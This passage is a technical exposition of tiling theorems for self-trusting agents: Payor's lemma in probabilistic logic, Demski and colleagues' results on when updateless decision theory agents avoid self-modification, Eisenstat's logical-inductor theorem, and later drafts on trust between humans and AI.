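| 1 | x → (□ₚx → x) | a truth of logic |
| 2 | □ₚx → □ₚ(□ₚx → x) | line 1: x is never more probable than a sentence that follows from it |
| 3 | □ₚ(□ₚx → x) → x | the assumption |
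| 4 | □ₚx → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ₚ(□ₚx → x) | line 4 is a theorem, so it has probability 1 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Löb's proof combines two uncertain beliefs and requires the agent to be certain of its own probabilities. In the argument here, line 2 passes from one belief to a logically weaker one, so the probability cannot fall, and the only other belief, at line 5, is a theorem. The agent does not need to know what probability it assigns to anything.

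Demski was unsure whether the rules for Pr are consistent once we add everything we expect of a probability. He lists four:

- Sentences that T proves have probability 1.
- Sentences that T refutes have probability 0.
- If T proves x → y, then Pr(x) ≤ Pr(y).
- Pr(x) + Pr(y) = Pr(x and y) + Pr(x or y).

All four hold in the basic theory of Cieśliński and colleagues, which is consistent, so Demski's rules are also consistent. This is a modest guarantee, because we could satisfy the rules without any intermediate probabilities by reading "x has probability 1" as "x is true" in Friedman and Sheard's theory of truth.

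In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to prove the lemma in Christiano's logic. The proof treats "x has probability 1" and "T proves x" as interchangeable. Demski objected in the comments that they are not, because the sentence "this sentence has probability less than 1" has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note saying that the post's framing was somewhat confused but standing by some of its core intuitions.

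A weaker version does hold in Christiano's logic. It replaces "T proves" with "P is certain of" throughout and uses a P that is certain of its own coherence. Line 2 then follows from coherence, and line 5 follows from line 4 by the reflection principle, for any threshold below 1. P is therefore certain of x. This doesn't establish that x is true, because P is also certain of some false sentences.

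Kumar applies the lemma to agents that need different amounts of confidence. Suppose households A, B and C from the well example have thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and let p be the highest, 0.95. E again means that everyone pays. Each household pays if the probability of □ₚE → E reaches its own threshold. If that probability is at least 0.95, it meets all three thresholds and everyone pays, so □ₚ(□ₚE → E) → E. By the lemma, everyone pays.

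A commenter on Kumar's post extended this to unreliable agents. Suppose each household is only 90 per cent likely to pay when its threshold is met. The chance that at least one household fails is then at most 30 per cent, so by the lemma E has a probability of at least 70 per cent. Demski replied that this conclusion is less closely tied to what the households do. It concerns their probability estimates, so it gives us reason to expect a well only if those estimates are accurate.

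The rule does not protect a household from defectors, although Kumar describes it as a formal version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors". Suppose C never pays, and everyone can prove this from C's program. Then E has probability 0, so □ₚE is false and □ₚE → E is certain. This meets A's and B's thresholds, so they pay for a well that nobody will build. This is the counterexample to Löb's theorem again, with E in place of 0 = 1. Löb's theorem prevented this outcome when all three households acted on proofs in the same sound theory. A household could protect itself by also requiring E to be probable before it pays. But then it would be consistent for all three to expect that nobody will pay, and for nobody to pay, as with the two versions of FairBot.

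## Tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic beliefs, but he did not prove that agents with such beliefs tile. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust* for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents don't need the soundness schema, but they do need to know how good a later choice will be before they make it, which is nearly as demanding.

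### Trust as a preference

A proof-based agent trusts its successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions are true. Demski and colleagues instead say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. An agent tiles if it trusts its own later selves in this sense.

We can trust an agent in this way without believing everything it concludes. A forecaster may be wrong one day in three, but if every change we could make to her methods would make her wrong more often, we trust her. We can also believe all of an agent's conclusions and still want to modify it, because it uses them to pursue a goal we do not share. Trust also depends on which modifications are available, so we can stop trusting an agent when someone invents a modification that would improve it.

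The definition also applies to people. A human trusts an AI system if she would not want it to decide differently. An AI system trusts its operators if it does not want to interfere when they try to change it or shut it down, which is a central part of what researchers call corrigibility.

In the formal setting, an agent receives an observation, which includes everything it remembers, and takes an action. A policy specifies an action for every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they force the agent to take particular actions in response to other observations. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

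Two different policies can therefore have the same effective behaviour. Suppose one agent's policy is to leave a door open at midnight, but also to rewire itself at noon so that it will shut the door instead. Another agent's policy is to pretend to rewire itself at noon and then shut the door at midnight. The two agents behave identically when seen from outside.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

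Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, picks the action or policy the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. A standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

An agent that sees heads and updates on it refuses to pay, because paying now only loses money. Before the toss, the same agent would have rewired itself to pay, because a policy of paying was worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars. Its way of deciding therefore does not tile. An agent that follows UDT keeps using its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw the coin, so it pays and has no reason to rewire itself.

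Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for one observation at a time. For each available action, it calculates the expected utility under the prior, supposing that the agent responds to the current observation with that action. Dai noticed that this can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself, and proposed UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies.

The difference matters in a game with a red and a green button. The agent presses one, then the experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

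Let q be the agent's probability that it presses red on the other try, and suppose that its choice on this try does not affect q. Pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better if q > 2/3. With q = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2, so UDT 1.0 presses red on both tries, which confirms its pessimistic belief about itself, and gets $5.

A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent would do the same if it could not tell the tries apart, because a single answer would then apply to both.

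Suppose that on the first try the agent with q = 0.8 can also press green and rewire itself to press green again. This option is worth $10, while the best ordinary action is worth $4, so UDT 1.0 rewires itself. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude situations like this one.

### Fairness and two short proofs

A tiling theorem also has to exclude worlds where agents gain by abandoning their design. If somebody offers a million dollars to any agent that deletes its decision rule, even an agent with an excellent rule may choose to delete it. Demski and colleagues therefore assume Policy Fairness, which means that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility.

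Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy to all the alternatives, because for every such policy there is an equally good one with the same effective behaviour and no self-modification.

This result does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because a single calculation fixes every answer the agent will give, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. The calculation is also infeasible for any realistic agent. With 100 possible observations and two actions for each, UDT 1.1 has to compare 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) policies, whereas UDT 1.0 compares two actions each time an observation arrives.

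Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 but needs a further assumption called Policy Coordination. This assumption requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its answers, taken separately, also looks at least as good as the actual answer. The button game violates this when q is 0.8, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green on either try looks worse than pressing red.

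Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Its actual policy would then include that action. By Policy Fairness, the policy with the same effective behaviour but no self-modification is equally good. By Policy Coordination, the ordinary action in that policy looks at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

The proof is valid, but it explains little about self-trust because it assumes that the agent has a favourable view of its own decisions. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for a replacement under which the agent must reason about how it decides.

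### Theorem 3

We only need to consider two decisions, one now and one later. (The formal setting has no notion of time, so these labels are only for convenience.) Let V(a) be the expected utility, under the prior, of taking action a now, and let V(a, b) be that of taking a now and b later. Suppose the agent can now take a self-modifying action m that forces it to take action f later. Let m′ be the harmless twin of m.

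Theorem 3 has five assumptions. "Argmax" in their names means the option with the highest value.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action forces exactly one answer, to a different observation, and the forced answer is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Taking m is worth exactly as much as taking m′ now and f later without being forced.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Some pair of actions, one now and one later, has the highest value. Suppose the agent knows only that its later action will be the one from this best pair, without knowing which action that is. Its best action now must then be worth at least as much as the best pair.
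- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the later action in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it need not know which action that is.

The proof is a chain of comparisons, in which a stands for any ordinary action now and b for any action later:

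| Step | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) = V(m′, f) | Fine-Grained Fairness, with f as the only answer that m forces |
| 2 | ≤ the highest V(a, f) | m′ is one of the ordinary actions |
| 3 | ≤ the highest V(a, b) | f is one of the later actions |
| 4 | ≤ the highest V(a, "the later action from the best pair") | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 5 | = the highest V(a, "the later action that looks best on its own") | Action Coordination |
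| 6 | = the highest V(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent already knows that it will act this way, so the condition adds nothing |

The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action, and UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer it.

Action Coordination excludes the button game with q = 0.8, where red looks best on its own but pressing green both times is best. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, requires that learning one answer never changes which other answer is best. The button game violates this requirement too, because an agent that learned it had pressed green on the other try would switch from red to green.

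### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Unlike the agents in Theorems 1 and 2, this agent reasons about its later choice through the rule that produces it. Most of the difficulty is at step 4. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

If the agent obeys the ordinary rules of probability, "almost" is too generous. Suppose it must decide now how to pack for a journey, and later which route to take:

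| | Coast | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| **Pack light** | 8 | 6 |
| **Pack heavy** | 5 | 4 |

The agent has not yet worked out which route it will choose, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to taking the hills. Packing light therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Packing light and rewiring itself to take the coast has a utility of 8, so the agent prefers to rewire itself.

Faith in Joint Argmax fails here by 0.6. It can hold only if the average of the possible later values equals the highest of them, which requires every value that counts towards the average to equal the highest. So every later action that the agent still considers possible after its best present action must be as good as the best later action. If only one later action is best, the agent must already be certain that it will take that action. It can be uncertain only about how it will choose between equally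 good options.

The proof-based parent was in a similar position, since it could rely on a successor's proof about an action only if it could have proved the same thing itself. But the difficulty is now a matter of degree. If the agent reduces its doubt about the route from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, its preference for rewiring itself falls from 0.6 to 0.02. A small loss of utility from rewiring would then be enough to stop it. The difficulty caused by Löb's theorem can't be reduced gradually in this way, because a proof-based agent either has a proof or does not.

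Theorem 3 also assumes that a probability distribution can reason about itself. At steps 4 and 5, the agent forms an expectation about an action that it describes in terms of its own expectations. Christiano's reflection principle allows some reasoning of this kind without contradiction, and Demski and colleagues think using the principle explicitly would improve the theorem. The result would still be unrealistic, because nobody can compute such a distribution.

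Demski and colleagues describe the limits on self-modification as severe. A self-modifying action always works, changes one answer, and cannot inspect the current policy and adjust it accordingly. They expect that later theorems can relax some of these limits, but not all of them if the agent has to learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

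The conclusion is only about what the agent prefers, given its own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, as in the procrastination paradox, the agent may turn down a modification that would have helped it.

### Eisenstat's theorem for logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat had already proved a tiling result for agents that are less certain about their own calculations. His agent is a logical inductor, whose beliefs are market prices that improve as it calculates. Each day it chooses action 0 or 1, and its utility is a computable, continuous function of the infinite sequence of actions. Later actions make less and less difference to a continuous utility, so Eisenstat rescales the stakes each day to keep the comparison from becoming trivial.

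The agent compares choosing for itself with handing its choices to another program, B, for a fixed number of days. For any B that runs fast enough, the agent eventually expects its own choices to be at least as good as B's, apart from an error that shrinks towards 0.

The proof is by induction on the number of days the agent follows B. Today the agent takes the action it considers better, so it expects to do at least as well as by taking B's action. If it takes B's action today anyway, then by the same rule it will consider its own action tomorrow at least as good as B's. In the limit, a logical inductor's present expectations agree with what it expects to expect later, so it can accept tomorrow's comparison today. It therefore expects following B for two days to be no better than following it for one, and the same argument applies to each further day up to the fixed number.

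This argument needs its own version of Faith in Joint Argmax. The value of "I choose an action" must approach the value of the particular action the agent goes on to choose, even after several days of following B. This condition can fail if the environment predicts the agent's action and punishes exactly that action, because the agent then expects 0 from choosing but may expect ½ from either particular action.

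The theorem also applies to far fewer programs than it appears to. The proof requires the agent to work out B's actions explicitly, so B has to produce them without consulting the environment or the agent's prices. The agent therefore learns to prefer itself only to programs that it can simulate, and the theorem doesn't cover successors of similar or greater ability.

Treating utility as a function of the actions alone is another limitation. It means the agent can always recompute what it would have earned by acting differently, which solves the five-and-ten problem, but it cannot represent a world that responds to predictions of the agent, as Omega does. We could use conditional probabilities instead, but a particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions may have a probability of about one in a million. Dividing by such a small number turns a slight error in the prices into a large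 error in the expected utility.

Forgetting also causes problems. The traders in Eisenstat's market receive a list of the agent's past actions, because otherwise they might never find the sentences that describe its situation. If the agent forgets some of these actions, its later self may judge the options with less information than the present agent has, so the present agent can no longer defer to that judgement.

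The number of days has to stay fixed because the agent must learn to evaluate every possible history of that length. Each extra day doubles the number of histories, and new ones may appear faster than the agent can learn to evaluate them. Small risks of a mistake also add up over many rewrites. Similarly, a swimmer may know that she would reach a distant island if she kept swimming, yet stay on shore because her small doubts about whether she will keep going at each stage add up.

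### A plan for bounded reasoners

Demski and colleagues also want to replace the ideal prior in their theorems with logical induction. This creates a problem for UDT, because the early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything. An agent that keeps to the commitments it would have made at the start would be acting on beliefs it formed before it had done much reasoning.

A variation on counterfactual mugging suggests a possible solution. Omega uses a biased coin, and the agent initially considers every bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega shows the agent some practice tosses, which give it evidence about the bias. UDT 1.1's recommendation depends on how Omega decides whether to pay the $100.

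Suppose Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing these same practice tosses. If the agent infers from the tosses that heads has probability p, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, so the agent should pay only if p is below 10/11. But Omega might instead average over all the practice tosses the agent could have seen, and pay the $100 with the probability that the agent would have handed over its $10. Tails has an overall probability of ½, so agreeing to pay after a given set of tosses adds $50 times the probability of that set to the agent's expected winnings. It subtracts at most $10 times the same probability, so the agent should always pay, whatever bias the tosses suggest.

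UDT 1.1 thus uses the evidence if Omega uses it and ignores it otherwise. Demski and colleagues would like a bounded agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, acting on its latest calculations unless it has a particular reason to keep to an earlier commitment.

They do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. They propose treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. But a sentence that states the whole list is much longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor does not assign that sentence a meaningful probability.

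Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction assigns probabilities to these long sentences. It requires today's price for a sentence to equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by how likely the agent considers each one. If the price today is 0.5, the agent might give equal probability to prices of 0.4 and 0.6 tomorrow. The agent can then treat the change in its beliefs as an ordinary update on new information. However, an agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also satisfies the requirement, and it would have given probability 0 to any change that did occur.

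Demski and colleagues suggest two more conditions. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances, even very long ones. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier tried to combine UDT with logical induction, but found neither a satisfactory version of UDT nor a tiling theorem.

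### Work since March 2025

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, addresses the assumption that self-modification always works. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes the paper as an incremental improvement. The agent now gives every action some probability of disrupting its own computation, whereas before, self-modifying actions were a separate class with known effects. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, which any accident might damage.

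Scott Garrabrant suggested the paper's main idea, which is to let separate instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the button game, communication would help if the agent could learn on the second try that it had already pressed green. It would then press green again, and on the first try it could count on this. In his notes on writing the paper, Demski says that his original informal proof was wrong and that he restarted the formal draft several times (abramdemski, 2025). He also used the work to test how much the language model Claude 4 could help with the details.

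The 2026 draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the most demanding assumption of Theorem 3. It is unsigned but probably by Eduard Kapelko. It appears on the website of a mathematics PhD student who calls himself Ed and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects, and Kapelko is the sole author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025). No independent check of the draft's proofs seems to have appeared.

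The draft first allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. Since the proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, the error does not grow in the remaining steps. The agent therefore prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one by at most ε. In the packing example, ε is 0.6.

To make ε shrink, the draft uses a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer designed in 2023. The agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and compares hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. Under suitable assumptions, its average error over all rounds tends to 0.

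An average error can tend to 0 while large errors continue for ever. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all the others. After 1,024 rounds there have been 11 errors, and the average is about 0.01. The agent may prefer to modify itself in each round with an error. If modifications are permanent, a single one is enough to replace the original design, so the result is weaker than a guarantee that the agent eventually stops wanting to change.

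The draft also has to replace the assumption of Action Coordination. One option is to require that the agent's present choice carries no information about its later one. Without this requirement, an action can look worse even though it is better whatever the agent does later. Suppose action A earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's later choice, and action B earns 0.8 or 0.1 respectively. A is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent expects to earn 0.2 after choosing A and 0.8 after choosing B, it will choose B.

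Alternatively, the agent can check that its chosen action is the best one whatever it does later. It then has no incentive to modify itself, but it may settle for a suboptimal policy.

In the most ambitious version, the agent explores by trying every pair of present and later actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a self-modifying action is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions, so the agent can learn that action's value without ever making an irreversible modification. This is an ingenious answer to the worry that an agent can't learn from permanent changes. The approach requires situations that recur with stable average rewards, and a world in which no experiment is fatal.

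The draft presents this as tiling without omniscience, but its learning agent chooses its present and later actions as a pair. For these two decisions it is closer to UDT 1.1 than to UDT 1.0. In the button game it would try all four combinations and find that pressing green twice works best. By the time it has learned enough to trust itself, it also knows what its later self will do in nearly every round. The theorem therefore relies on repeated experience instead of unlimited calculation, but it does not show how an agent could trust a later choice that it still cannot predict.

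Demski has turned from perfecting decision theory to a question closer to the situation of AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a MATS page for applicants to its research training programme, describes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other the progress of AI, and both act on their updated beliefs. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other. The 2026 draft does not cover this case, because its proof uses a single set of prices for an agent and its successor. Two inductors have two sets of prices, so the agent would need a reason to rely on prices it did not calculate.
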